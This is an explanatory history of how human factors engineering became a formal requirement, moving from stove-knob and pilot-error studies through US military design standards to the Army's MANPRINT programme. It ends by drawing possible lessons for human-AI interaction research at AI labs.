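# How human factors won a formal place in engineering, and what AI labs could learn from it

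## What human factors is, and what counts as a formal place in engineering

Human factors is the engineering discipline that fits machines to the people who use them. Its practitioners study what people can see, reach, remember and attend to, and apply the findings to the design of equipment, software and work. In 1991 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis defined human factors as a body of knowledge about human abilities and limitations, and human factors engineering as the use of that knowledge in design. His definition appears in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*. Many researchers call the field ergonomics, the US military calls it "human engineering", and makers of medical devices often call it "usability engineering". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, treats human factors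 engineering and usability engineering as synonyms in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016).

Definitions of human factors differ mainly in how ambitious they are. The professional societies include human well-being and the performance of the whole system among the discipline's aims. The FDA has a narrower aim, which is that devices be safe and effective for their intended users, and it treats convenience and satisfaction as secondary.

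### Use error, and a stove that invites it

On many kitchen stoves, the four burners form a square and the four knobs form a row, so the layout alone doesn't show which knob controls which burner. A cook who means to light the rear burner but lights the front one, which has a dish towel on it, has made a use error. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that produces a result the designer did not intend. The term does not imply blame. The FDA's definition is narrower because it also requires that the result surprise the user, that it cause harm or could cause harm, and that a fault in the device not be the only cause. When features of the equipment make a use error likely, it is called a design-induced error.

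To find out whether the cook or the layout is at fault, experimenters can keep the cooks the same and change the layout. Chapanis and Lindenbaum published a well-known study of stove controls in 1959. In such experiments, according to teaching slides from King Saud University, researchers showed people various arrangements of knobs and burners, asked them to turn on a particular burner, and counted the errors. The arrangements ranked in much the same order in two of the studies. *Can Human Error Be Stopped?* (Paradies, 2024) reports that in one experiment with students, about one try in ten went wrong on the worst arrangement, and there were no errors in 1,200 tries on the best. The students had the same training throughout, so a lack of training cannot explain the difference.

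Good layouts take more than common sense. *Control-Display Relationships on the Four-Burner Range* (1978), a follow-up to the 1959 study, surveyed 222 people about which knob they expected to work which burner. At least four pairings were common and none predominated, although 98% agreed that the right-hand knobs should work the right-hand burners and the left-hand knobs the left. Among 49 models on sale, the study found five arrangements. The most common was one that no respondent had chosen, and it broke even the left-right rule. Chapanis and Lindenbaum had published their study 19 years earlier, but publication by itself had not settled how manufacturers built stoves.

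### Blaming, training and redesigning

After a mistake, an organization can blame the operator, train the operator or change the design. James Reason, a psychologist who studied error, distinguished a "person approach" from a "systems approach", which Julia Strand explains in the Cognitive Science Society's *Building better cockpits*. Investigators who take the person approach look for carelessness or ineptitude and try to remedy the problem with better people. Those who take the systems approach look for the conditions that led a normal person to err. Researchers did this during and after the Second World War when they traced some "pilot errors" to look-alike controls. Training falls somewhere between the two, because a trainer may accept that anyone could make the mistake but leaves the equipment as it is and asks the user to compensate for it.

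The FDA ranks these remedies, following an international standard on risk management for medical devices. Manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, for example with a connector that does not fit the wrong socket. Protective measures such as guards, interlocks and alarms come next. Warnings, manuals and training come last because users have to remember the information or look it up, the label may not be at hand, and what people learn in training fades. The FDA also counts a reduced need for training among the benefits of human factors work.

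A large stove recall shows what happens when it is too late to redesign a product and only the lower-ranked remedies are left. In August 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced in *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) that people and pets could turn on the front-mounted knobs of about 1.12 million stoves by bumping into them. Samsung had received more than 300 reports since 2013, and the stoves had been involved in about 250 fires. The company offered free knob locks or covers, a protective measure that owners had to request and install themselves. Owners without them were told to keep children and pets away from the knobs and to check the knobs before going to bed. A change for future models was at least under discussion by June 2025, when CPSC staff joined a task group to consider proposals for the gas and electric stove standards (CPSC,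 *Staff meeting with Independent/Joint Task Group on Range Knobs*, 2025). *Home cooks should stop using recalled gas range immediately, US says* (McGreevy, 2026) reports a later recall of 3,820 Insignia gas stoves for the same reason, again with free knob covers.

Designers are still not responsible for everything a user does. The FDA excludes "abnormal use", meaning reckless use or sabotage that no reasonable interface could prevent. The US rule on cockpit equipment has similar exceptions for malice and recklessness, and another for errors of skill in flying the airplane by hand.

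### Five tests of a formal place

Human factors has a formal place in an industry when designers there cannot simply leave it out. Five tests show how far that is so:

1. There is a written requirement to design for the abilities and limits of users.
2. The developer must produce evidence of having met it.
3. Someone is able to refuse the product if the evidence falls short.
4. Specialists in human factors do the work.
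5. The work starts early enough to change the design.

A single sentence in a rule can both set a requirement and create a duty to produce evidence. Under the cockpit rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, a company that wants approval for a large airplane "must show" that trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is meant for. The authority does not have to prove that the cockpit is dangerous.

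The value of such a duty depends on what counts as evidence. The FDA describes a demanding form of evidence, the human factors validation test. Representative users perform every critical task with the final design under realistic conditions. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, or at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. The manufacturer's employees can almost never take part. Participants also may not think aloud as they work, a common technique in earlier trials, because people do not use devices that way in real life.

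Refusal can come before or after a product reaches its users. An aviation authority can withhold the type certificate, its approval of an aircraft design, and a buyer can reject a delivery. The stove recalls came late. Federal law forbids the sale of a recalled product, but Samsung's stoves had been on the market for eleven years when they were recalled.

An industry needs some way to tell human factors specialists from engineers with a passing interest in users. The International Ergonomics Association's *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)* (2021) provides one by describing the knowledge and skills of the profession. Universities can base their courses on this description, but it does not oblige any company to hire the graduates.

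Timing is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a late test produces the same paperwork as an early one. The FDA notes that a manufacturer can correct a flaw more easily and cheaply during development than after the final validation test. If a company skips the earlier trials and then finds a flaw in the final one, the final test has in effect served as its first trial.

A discipline can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a company builds control cabins for dockside cranes. Its handbook requires a usability test of every new cabin, and its four human factors specialists run the test well and write a frank report. But they first get into the cabin three weeks before delivery, when the factory has already cut the panels. The product manager reads the report and may ship anyway, and no customer or inspector asks to see it. The company has specialists, evidence and a requirement,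 although the requirement is its own and management could drop it at any time. But the report comes too late to change the design and nobody can use it to block the cabin, so a hoist lever that moves the wrong way would stay in the finished product.

A port then buys its cranes from a rival firm. Under the contract, the port's own operators must complete fifty lifts without moving the load in the wrong direction, and the port may reject any cabin in which they fail. The requirement, the evidence and the power to refuse are all real. But the rival employs nobody trained in human factors, and its engineers don't watch an operator at work until the day of the acceptance trial. When the trial goes badly, the cheapest fix is to add a warning label and a day of training.

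### Binding rules and guidance

Written requirements differ in force. Legislatures pass laws, and a law can empower an agency to issue regulations, which bind everyone within their scope. A standard is a technical document that a committee of experts and companies has agreed on, usually under an organization such as ASTM International or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is voluntary until a law, regulation or contract makes it compulsory. A contract clause binds only the parties who signed, though a large enough buyer can use its contracts to change the practices of a whole industry. Guidance is an authority's published, nonbinding advice on how to meet a requirement.

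Child safety gates show how laws, regulations and standards connect. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to adopt mandatory standards for durable infant and toddler products. For gates, the CPSC issued a regulation that incorporates an ASTM standard by reference, which makes the standard mandatory. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures* (2026) describes how ASTM's revisions become binding. A revision becomes mandatory, normally 180 days after ASTM notifies the commission, unless the commission objects within 90 days. ASTM revised the standard in 2023 but sent no notice, so that version never became binding. It did send notice of its next revision, which bans built-in pet doors because a child can escape through one or trap their head in it, and the commission set July 19, 2026 as the date the ban would take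 effect. US rules on how medical device manufacturers manage quality have also incorporated an ISO standard by reference since February 2, 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

Agencies mark guidance by their choice of verb. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. In another document, quoted in RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, the FDA writes that "applicable recommendations should, and applicable requirements must, be followed". In *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the advisory circular that accompanies its cockpit rule, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states plainly that its advice is "neither mandatory nor regulatory in nature".

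Companies often follow guidance anyway, because a manufacturer who uses the circular's methods knows that the FAA accepts them in principle, while one who prefers another method must first get the agency's agreement. The FAA can still demand more evidence if it concludes that the circular's methods would not satisfy the rule. The rule also needs the guidance, because a rule alone can be too vague to check. It requires, for instance, that cockpit information be "clear and unambiguous", and engineers can disagree for a long time about what that means. The FAA conceded that findings on such requirements vary with interpretation, and that before 2013 applicants had little or no guidance on how to deal with design-related error. But a company can ignore guidance that has no rule behind it, so such guidance is not a written requirement in the sense of the five tests.

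### The possible levers, and the question for AI labs

Several forces could have moved developers to give human factors a formal place, and each might also influence developers in the future. Accidents attract public attention and give investigators a record of what went wrong. Regulators can withhold approval or force a product off the market, and buyers can write their demands into contracts. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make a bad design expensive. Professional bodies train specialists, draft standards and argue for their use.

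The same levers might matter to a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The nearest equivalent of human factors there is human-AI interaction research, the study of how people use, understand and rely on AI systems and how those systems affect them. Many of the problems it studies are older than the models. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in a computing society's magazine, takes four from aviation and industrial control. People watching for rare events struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Those who must suddenly take over from an automatic system often lack a clear picture of the situation. Skills decline when a machine does the work, and users tend to accept a machine's output without question, which is known as automation bias. The FDA gives automation as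 an example of designing an error out, so a remedy for one kind of use error can produce others. Human factors specialists have studied these problems for decades, largely apart from the human-computer interaction researchers who study everyday software. The history of their discipline may help settle which levers secured it a requirement, evidence, a power of refusal, specialists and early timing, and whether those levers could do the same for human-AI interaction research inside the labs.

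## US military standards: from pilot-error studies to a contract requirement

In 1947 the psychologist Paul Fitts and Captain Richard Jones, both at the Army Air Forces' engineering center at Wright Field in Ohio, reported that pilots at every level of experience made mistakes with controls and instruments, and that better design could prevent many of them. It took until 1968 for the Department of Defense to issue a human engineering standard that covered all military equipment and that any service could write into a contract. For much of that time, the people who had studied the problem could advise designers but not overrule them.

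### What the pilots reported

At the time, the Air Force attributed about three quarters of major aircraft accidents to pilot error. The label explained little, because investigators could seldom question the pilot and had to infer his mistake from the accident. Walter Grether, a colleague of Fitts, recalled this in a memoir reprinted in *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995).

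Fitts and Jones instead turned to pilots who could still describe what had gone wrong. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), one of their two reports, analyzed 270 errors in reading instruments. They and three colleagues interviewed fifty pilots individually, giving each the questions about a day ahead and recording the interviews in full on magnetic wire. They interviewed another fifty in small groups and sent out a printed form. Of the 524 forms returned, 187 described an error with an instrument. They asked each pilot to describe one error in detail, either his own or one he had watched someone else make. They accepted only first-hand accounts and kept the pilots anonymous. In a later review, *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) called this the critical-incident technique and classed it as a way to find problems that experiments could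 then investigate.

The 270 accounts fell into nine groups:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or with a pointer and a numbered window | 18% |
| Reading an indication backward, so that the correction made things worse | 17% |
| Misunderstanding a hand signal, warning light, horn or radio signal | 14% |
| Being unable to see the markings clearly | 14% |
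| Mistaking one instrument for another, or failing to find it | 13% |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 9% |
| Misreading the numbers on a scale or the spaces between them | 6% |
| Confusion when bodily sensations contradicted the instruments | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 4% |

Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The dial was less than three inches across, but it had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet. That made some 2,000 intervals, too many for one sweep of a single pointer, so the instrument had three. A pilot could misread the thousands pointer and still get the hundreds right. Pilots who made this mistake usually believed they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot, practicing night landings at a field 1,000 feet above sea level, meant to circle at 2,500 feet but flew the whole pattern 1,000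 feet too low and hit the ground short of the runway. The bomber bounced in an open field, and he managed to land it.

The companion report, on 460 errors in operating controls, began with how the Army Air Forces divided responsibility. According to a passage quoted in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), engineers answered for mechanical failures, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations answered for pilots' mistakes. That division left no one responsible for a badly placed lever. Fitts and Jones proposed that a great many accidents resulted directly from the design of equipment and its position in the cockpit.

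A newspaper story from just after the war, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives proportions for an unnamed Air Force study that is almost certainly this one. In half of the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, such as moving a control too far or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were cases of forgetting. In the rest, the pilot moved a control the wrong way, moved it by accident or could not reach it. About one error in five involved the four handles that control engine power. Pilots had to use these in a fixed order, but few airplanes had them arranged in that order. One error in eight came from confusing the controls for the wing flaps and the wheels.

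Four decades later, researchers asked drivers and computer users adapted versions of the pilot-error questions. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) reports that the categories for control errors also applied to these groups, and applied better than the categories for instrument errors.

Accounts like these are good evidence that an error happens, but not of how often. Pilots killed by their mistakes could not report them. The form produced fewer usable replies about instruments than about controls, and Fitts and Jones could not tell whether pilots made fewer instrument errors, failed to notice them or forgot them. They also stated that the study assumed many "pilot errors" were really design faults, so the accounts could illustrate that assumption but not test it. The strongest hint in its favor was that experienced pilots had made many of the errors. First pilots made 125 of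 the 270 and cadets 48, but without the hours each group had flown, these counts don't show which group made errors more often.

Fitts and Jones listed several remedies for control errors, including standard layouts, simpler layouts, placing controls in order of use, and interlocks. The instrument report was more cautious. It concluded that proper design should eliminate most of the errors, but only after a great deal of further research. It formally recommended that other laboratories at Wright Field review ten suggestions and comment on a list of research problems, but it didn't require anyone to change an instrument.

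### Chapanis and the B-17

A famous story about Alphonse Chapanis, who later studied stove controls, involves pilots confusing flaps and wheels. In Walsh's version, Chapanis was the first military psychologist at Wright Field's Aero Medical Laboratory, and during the war he investigated a run of landing accidents in B-17 bombers and two other types of aircraft. Pilots who meant to raise the flaps after landing were retracting the wheels. The two controls were nearly identical and sat side by side. On the C-47 transport they were farther apart and worked differently, and C-47 pilots did not make the mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tired wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the confusion almost disappeared. After the war, shaped knobs became standard around the world.

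The comparison with the C-47 follows the same logic as the stove experiments. But Walsh was writing some eighty years later, and she gives no accident counts and no source for the story. Documents from the time confirm that the problem was real and that psychologists worked on shaped knobs. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, a volume of wartime and postwar studies edited by Fitts (1947), has two chapters on the subject, the first by Joseph Weitz of the Army Air Forces' School of Aviation Medicine. According to Grether, William Jenkins tested which knobs people could tell apart by touch, but the changes in actual cockpits were mainly the work of another laboratory, the one responsible for designing crew stations.

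Neither Grether's memoir nor Fitts's preface mentions Chapanis. That counts only a little against the story, because both men were mainly describing their own unit, which opened in July 1945, after most of the events. It is harder to accept that his knobs solved the problem in airplanes generally. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* reported that most airplanes after the war still had the two controls in the same area, sometimes with the same shape, and that a senior accident investigator was still asking for standard cockpits. Chapanis may well have found the fault in the B-17 and devised a fix, but getting that fix into other airplanes took more experimenters and a laboratory with authority over cockpits.

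Shaped knobs could not prevent every version of the mistake either. In five of the instrument study's accounts, pilots mixed up hand signals, such as those for "raise flaps" and "retract landing gear". In six more, someone saw another man reach for a control and took it as the signal to retract the landing gear.

### Staff and money without authority

Fitts wrote in 1949 that before the war, psychologists had usually accepted the engineers' machines as given and looked for ways to help people adapt to them. The war changed this first in Britain, where a unit at Cambridge University studied the design of aviation and armored-force equipment. In the United States, on May 29, 1945, Army Air Forces headquarters issued a directive calling for a psychological research facility at Wright Field. The Psychology Branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory opened on July 1 under Fitts.

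The branch had ample resources. Most of its first staff came from the wartime program that had selected and classified aircrew. Other projects in the laboratory had money left over, and Grether remembered that they "literally deluged" the newcomers with it. The psychologists were soon hurrying to write equipment orders and contracts for university research. Other Wright Field laboratories also transferred funds and asked the branch to supervise studies in their areas.

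The Engineering Division had fifteen laboratories, and other laboratories kept control of aircraft instruments, radios, gunsights and crew-station layout. Fitts described the branch's work as doing research, coordinating university projects, consulting with engineers and liaising with outside bodies. Its members could comment on a full-scale cockpit model, but they could not stop anyone from building the cockpit. According to Grether, the engineers were happy to talk once they understood that the psychologists had not come to take over their equipment.

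Whether the branch's findings changed a piece of equipment depended on who controlled its design. Julien Christensen, a former navigator on the staff, tested several designs of the plotter that navigators used on their charts, then produced a better one, which the Air Force made standard. Grether tested nine altitude displays on pilots and college students and found that they made almost no errors with a single pointer that turned once every 1,000 feet, next to a counter for the thousands. Experiments elsewhere had similar results. But the altimeter was controlled by engineers outside the branch, who kept the three-pointer design, which was mechanically reliable, for about another twenty years. They adopted the clearer display when air traffic control needed a new mechanism that could transmit altitude to the ground automatically.

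The engineers were sometimes right to resist. Several experiments had found that people read the artificial horizon more naturally when the moving part represented the airplane instead of the horizon. The designers never seriously considered the change, and Grether later thought they were probably right. The standard instrument became a stabilized sphere that could show the airplane in any position, and he knew of no way for the psychologists' preferred display to do that. If the branch had been able to veto designs in the 1940s, it might have imposed the wrong display.

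Fitts wrote in the 1947 volume that, to be useful to designers, research had to show how much the size of a dial affects how well people read it, not just that it does. An engineer who has to fit a dial into a crowded panel needs to know how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in size. It was just as important for designers to have these numbers before they began, because late changes were expensive and often meant retraining people who had learned the old version.

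### From a missile exhibit to a standard for all equipment

In the 1950s the services collected such numbers in an advisory joint guide to equipment design. The first binding versions came soon afterward. Gerald Chaikin of the Army's Human Engineering Laboratory, who had helped write the study that led to the merged standard of 1968, traced the standard's predecessors in *Human Engineering Design Criteria* (1978).

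This line of standards appears to begin with an Air Force exhibit, a document attached to a contract, dated August 1, 1957. Chaikin counted only exhibits that the services applied to more than one contract. By November 1958 a revised version was titled "Human Engineering Design Standards for Missile System Equipment". It took much of its material from fourteen earlier publications, including three chapters of the joint guide. On November 5, 1959, the Air Force reissued nearly the same text as MIL-STD-803, the first military standard for human engineering design. It now applied to the ground equipment that supports aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. Between 1964 and 1967 the Air Force expanded it into three parts, covering ground equipment, facilities and the vehicles.

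The Army developed its standard in a similar way. It wrote human factors criteria for its Pershing missile, turned them into a standard for the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in October 1961, and upgraded that to MIL-STD-1248 in January 1964. Some of its coverage resembled the Air Force's, probably because both services drew on the same sources, but the Army used measurements of its own soldiers, including soldiers in arctic clothing. The Navy never wrote a general standard. Its most prominent document was a detailed two-volume set for its submarines' missiles, and engineers elsewhere borrowed from it.

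By the mid-1960s, a contractor working for two services could face two sets of rules on the same subject. In October 1965, Chaikin and a colleague finished a study that proposed a single standard for aerospace and missile equipment. After the services and industry commented, the Department of Defense widened the proposed standard to cover all military systems, equipment and facilities, and issued it as MIL-STD-1472 on February 9, 1968. Of the 51 sources it cited, 39 came from the earlier standards.

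Much of the early research examined pilots' errors, but the first standards covered missiles. Chaikin does not explain why, though some reasons seem likely. Missiles were new, so the military had no large stock of old panels to replace and few crews to retrain, and the objections that Fitts had described hardly applied. Cockpits, by contrast, already had engineers in charge of them. Even the Air Force's 1967 standard for aerospace vehicles contained no criteria for the pilot's and copilot's stations and only cited other references. Organization may also have mattered, because a ballistic missile program involved many contractors and a common exhibit let the buyer set the same requirements for each.

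No accident, law or regulator figures in Chaikin's account. The services were buying equipment, and they wrote down what they wanted.

### What a number gives a contracting officer

When the Air Force rewrote MIL-STD-803 in January 1964, it replaced adjectives with numbers where it could. For example, it changed the required clearance around indicator lights from "sufficient" to at least three quarters of an inch.

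Suppose a contractor delivers a launch console with a switch housing half an inch from a warning light. Under the old wording, the contractor can claim that half an inch is enough. The contracting officer, who administers the contract, is probably not a psychologist and has to find an expert who disagrees, and the contractor can find one who agrees. If the officer insists on a change, the contractor may argue that the government is asking for something new and should pay for it. The 1964 wording sets a minimum distance, so the officer can settle the question by measuring the gap. An inspector can even catch the fault on the drawing, before anyone cuts the panel, and every company that bids for the work knows in advance what it will have to provide.

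The numbers in a military standard could be less scientific than they looked. Many of the requirements for controls in MIL-STD-1472 go back to a 1956 chapter of the joint guide by Ely, Thomson and Orlansky. They warned, in capital letters, that most of their recommended values rested on their own judgment and observation instead of published research, and that unusual conditions might call for other values. Chaikin compared the two texts and found that the standard had very faithfully turned the recommendations into requirements. He still thought that the values had held up over time, and that most of the standard drew on research and principles about human performance. But many of the figures were round numbers, and he advised treating them as such. It makes little sense to order a redesign because a control needs 31 pounds of force when the standard allows at most 30, but a one-pound error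 matters far more when the required minimum is two pounds.

Chaikin reports that when the editors added rounded metric equivalents to the standard, they received numerous complaints from users that the conversions were not exact to half a dozen decimal places.

The figures also depended on who had been measured. The Air Force's 1967 standard for vehicles used data on flying personnel. The December 1974 revision of MIL-STD-1472 added measurements of women, and a further change in 1978 drew on a new survey of women in the Army.

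Revision could also remove a numerical limit. Under the Army's 1964 standard, assemblies weighing more than ten pounds "should have convenient handles". By 1974, MIL-STD-1472 required handles, or some other means of grasping, on all units "designed to be removed and replaced", whatever they weighed. The wording had changed from "should" to "shall", but the requirement had become harder to check. One designer might fit handles only to units that he intended people to swap out, and another to anything that a technician could conceivably take off. Chaikin advised looking up the old standard, where the ten-pound limit at least showed the concern behind the requirement.

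### The product and the work behind it

MIL-STD-1472 set requirements for the equipment. A companion specification, MIL-H-46855, also from 1968, set out the human engineering work that the contractor had to do in three stages. In the analysis stage, the contractor established what the system had to do, divided the functions between people and machines, and examined the tasks left to people. In design and development, the contractor had to apply the findings to the equipment, using studies and mock-ups where needed. In testing and evaluation, the contractor checked whether people could operate and maintain the equipment.

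On the launch console, MIL-STD-1472 would set the space around the warning light, but a console could have correct clearances throughout and still have a light that nobody needs. MIL-H-46855 would require the contractor to ask who watches the light, what else that person is doing when it comes on, and whether the machine should handle the fault automatically.

The origin of MIL-H-46855 is harder to trace than the design standard's, and Chaikin's history does not mention it. He does write that the 1965 study explored "a minimum package of human engineering requirements" for the three services and produced the proposed design standard as a by-product. The package therefore probably included rules for the contractor's work from the beginning.

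Once a contract cited the two documents, the contractor was as obliged to do the work and meet the dimensions they specified as it was to deliver a missile with the promised range. If the contract cited only the design standard, the contractor was free to design the console first and measure it afterward. A buyer who relied on MIL-H-46855 alone could receive thorough analyses and still have to argue with the contractor about what "sufficient" meant.

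The buyer could also cut both documents down. Under a 1977 Defense Department directive, program offices were to select the standards that clearly applied, impose only the minimum necessary requirements, adjust those to suit the system, and ask prospective contractors for suggestions. Chaikin, who worked for the buyer, welcomed this and said the days of rigid adherence "to the nearest millimeter" were over. Such adjustments could spare a contractor a pointless redesign over one pound of force, but a program short of money could also use them to justify dropping requirements.

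### The five tests applied

By 1968 the military had a written human factors requirement, but it applied only to contracts that cited it. Earlier advice from the Psychology Branch was not binding, however good the experiments behind it were.

The contractor also had to produce evidence, which for the design standard could be as simple as a drawing with the right dimensions. Such a drawing is easy to check but shows little about how people will perform with the whole console. The testing stage of MIL-H-46855 was more like the FDA's human factors validation test, because it concerned people doing the tasks the equipment was meant for.

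The standards differed most from earlier practice in giving the military, as the buyer, the power to refuse a design. Grether could show that pilots misread the altimeter, but engineers were free to keep it. Under the standards, a contracting officer could reject a control that didn't comply or order a redesign. Human factors specialists did not have this power themselves, and the buyer could also grant a waiver. The program office therefore decided how much weight to give the specialists' objections against cost and schedule.

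The Army set up a human engineering laboratory around 1951, the Navy had several research units, and the profession had its own society from 1957. Chaikin assumed that both the government and its contractors employed human factors engineers. In the 1980s, Grether estimated that the United States had several thousand, spread across the Defense Department, industry, consulting firms and universities. MIL-H-46855 required analyses that someone had to carry out, so each contract that cited it created work for these specialists.

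A contractor could satisfy much of MIL-STD-1472 with a late inspection, while the analyses in MIL-H-46855 were meant for the start of a design, as Fitts had wanted in 1947. But MIL-H-46855 took effect only when the contract did. By then the service had usually decided what kind of weapon it wanted, and often how many people would be available to operate and maintain it.

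## The US Army's MANPRINT programme and the later loosening of military standards

From 1968, any US military service could write human engineering into a weapons contract. In 1981, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that troops still could not properly operate or maintain many of their weapons. GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* describes a tank hatch too small for a soldier in winter clothing, and a hand-held missile that tended to miss because firing it startled the operator. Another missile, an antitank weapon, required its operator to keep still for longer than a normal person can while guiding it to the target.

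### What the design standard left out

Most of the military's human factors standards and handbooks covered only people's physical characteristics and the equipment they touched, such as how far apart to put two switches. They included little about how skilled or tired the soldiers using the equipment would be, or whether the Army would have enough of them. GAO found that the services had no common way to forecast their recruits' skills five to ten years ahead, when weapons then being designed would reach them.

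Testing did little to make up for this. The services' test organizations told GAO that they could often study human reliability only when doing so didn't interfere with other tests. In early trials the operators were usually the contractor's engineers and technicians, who tended to be more skilled than the troops who would use the weapon. Testers paid even less attention to the people who would repair it.

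Two studies that GAO cites, one by the Defense Department and one by a contractor, estimated that human error caused at least half of the failures of major systems. GAO thought the share was large but said nobody could estimate it accurately from the existing records, because units usually reported such failures as faults in the equipment.

The design standard, MIL-STD-1472, had fallen behind even on controls and displays. Woodson and Coburn (1980) reviewed it for the Army, with help from human factors specialists in industry, in *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Modern Control/Display Components and Standard Parts*. It gave very little guidance on cathode-ray screens, which were by then widely used, and was weak on keyboards. Some of its requirements conflicted with other military standards, so contractors had to keep asking for waivers of one or the other. Most of its figures for the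 resistance of controls still appeared to be estimates.

### Weapons that met the specification without the soldier

General Maxwell Thurman, then the Army's personnel chief, asked the Army Research Institute to trace how several weapons had come to be the way they were. *Reverse Engineering* (Promisel, Hartel and colleagues, 1985) examined four weapons.

One was the Stinger, an antiaircraft missile that one person aims and fires. The gunner had to identify the aircraft, judge its range and raise the launcher to the right angle, and the study found all three tasks especially or unnecessarily difficult. A large share of the gunners had low scores on the Army's aptitude test, and these gunners could not hit aircraft as often as the Army required. The requirements also called for a weapon that one person could carry, but never defined what that meant. Lieutenant Colonel Mitch Howell, an Army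 specialist, said that the first version took so long to fire that an aircraft could be five miles past the gunner before he was ready (Garamone, 1998, *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology*).

The Army's scoring rules for the Black Hawk helicopter allowed testers to leave out failures caused by soldiers. In a 1979 trial, the helicopter flew for an average of 3.32 hours between failures when testers left these out, and 2.32 hours when they counted them. Promisel and colleagues concluded that the Black Hawk met its hardware specifications if human-caused failures were excluded, but the criterion printed beside these results is 4.0 hours, which neither figure reaches. The gap between the two figures is more important, because Army units have to fly with the soldiers they have, so the lower figure was closer to what they could expect.

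The crews of a new rocket launcher had scored higher on the aptitude test than other recruits for three years running, and nobody had tried the launcher with lower-scoring crews. The Army therefore could not tell how much the launcher's performance depended on the ability of its crews.

The Army already knew about these problems. In 1980 Generals George Blanchard and Walter Kerwin had told the chief of staff that no one was in charge of fitting weapons to the available soldiers, and that contractors had no incentive to do it well. GAO's *The Army Can Better Integrate Manpower, Personnel, And Training* (1985) reports that the Army then used or commissioned more than fifty studies in about four years, and that many of the same problems remained. Three Army organizations were each writing their own plan to solve them.

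### MANPRINT: six subjects and a place in the score

The Army's answer was a program called MANPRINT, short for "manpower and personnel integration". General Richard Thompson coined the name in 1984, according to Middlebrooks, in a later report for the Army Research Laboratory, and the program became a directorate in the personnel chief's office in 1987. It joined six subjects, which the Army calls domains:

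- manpower, or how many people a system needs
- personnel, or what abilities they must have
- training
- human factors engineering
- system safety
- health hazards

Separate offices had handled these subjects, although a decision about one often changes another. Defense contractors told GAO, for example, that the usual response to a shortage of skilled soldiers was more automation. But this made the electronics more complex and could require the Army to stock more spare parts.

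The Army gave authority over MANPRINT to its deputy chief of staff for personnel, who was not responsible for buying weapons. He or his representative already sat on the council that advised the Secretary of the Army on whether a weapon should enter its next stage of development. But GAO found that his staff officers each decided what to examine before a meeting, and were not always aware of important reports. In 1985 the Army authorized him to write rules for every agency involved and created a senior civilian post to lead the work. This gave human factors an advocate at the meetings where programs could be stopped, but the Secretary still made the final decision.

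The Army also considered MANPRINT when choosing between bidders. According to *MANPRINT In The Source Selection Process* (1987), a handbook Automation Research Systems wrote for the Army, the Army told bidders in a June 1987 policy to address MANPRINT in every relevant part of a proposal and again in a separate major section. The MANPRINT evaluators reported directly to the chairman of the evaluation board, so that engineers or accountants could not bury their findings in another report.

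MANPRINT's weight in the score varied with the product. The handbook suggests a low weight for ammunition, since the soldier has little influence on whether a round fires, and a higher one for a shoulder-fired weapon. Evaluators could use only the criteria that the Army had published in its request for proposals, so a specialist who arrived after the request went out was too late to add any, even if the design was bad.

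For the Comanche, a new scout and attack helicopter, MANPRINT and training made up 17.5% of a bid's score. Reliability and logistics had the same weight, and technical merit had 35%. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, argues that with such weights a company could win or lose the contract on its plans for MANPRINT and training. Earlier contracts set minimum requirements, and a bidder gained nothing by exceeding them. The new scoring gave companies a reason to compete on human factors.

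### The T800 engine and the billions saved on paper

The Comanche's engine, the T800, was the first Army development program in which MANPRINT played a major role. In its request for proposals, the Army ruled out any increase in the number or skill of mechanics. The winning partnership of two engine makers, Allison and Garrett, designed the engine around that limit:

- It consists of modules that mechanics can replace separately, so it needs no scheduled overhaul.
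- Mechanics don't need torque wrenches, and after a repair they don't have to calibrate or adjust the engine in the field.
- Each of its 19 electrical connectors has a different arrangement of pins, so a mechanic cannot plug one into the wrong socket.
- The oil level is visible from above without removing any parts.

The U.S. Army's promotional page *The MANPRINT Program* states that a unit can maintain the engine with six common hand tools and that depots need 76% fewer tools. Booher reports that the engine requires up to 40% less training than comparable engines. The connectors are the most convincing example because anyone can check them on the engine, and they remove a use error instead of warning against it.

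MANPRINT sometimes favored using more people. The Army had hoped that one pilot could fly the Comanche. A workload model predicted that even with extensive automation, a lone pilot would be overloaded at ten points in the planned missions, while a crew of two would never be. The Army chose two seats, although it expected the larger cockpit to need 12% more maintenance staff.

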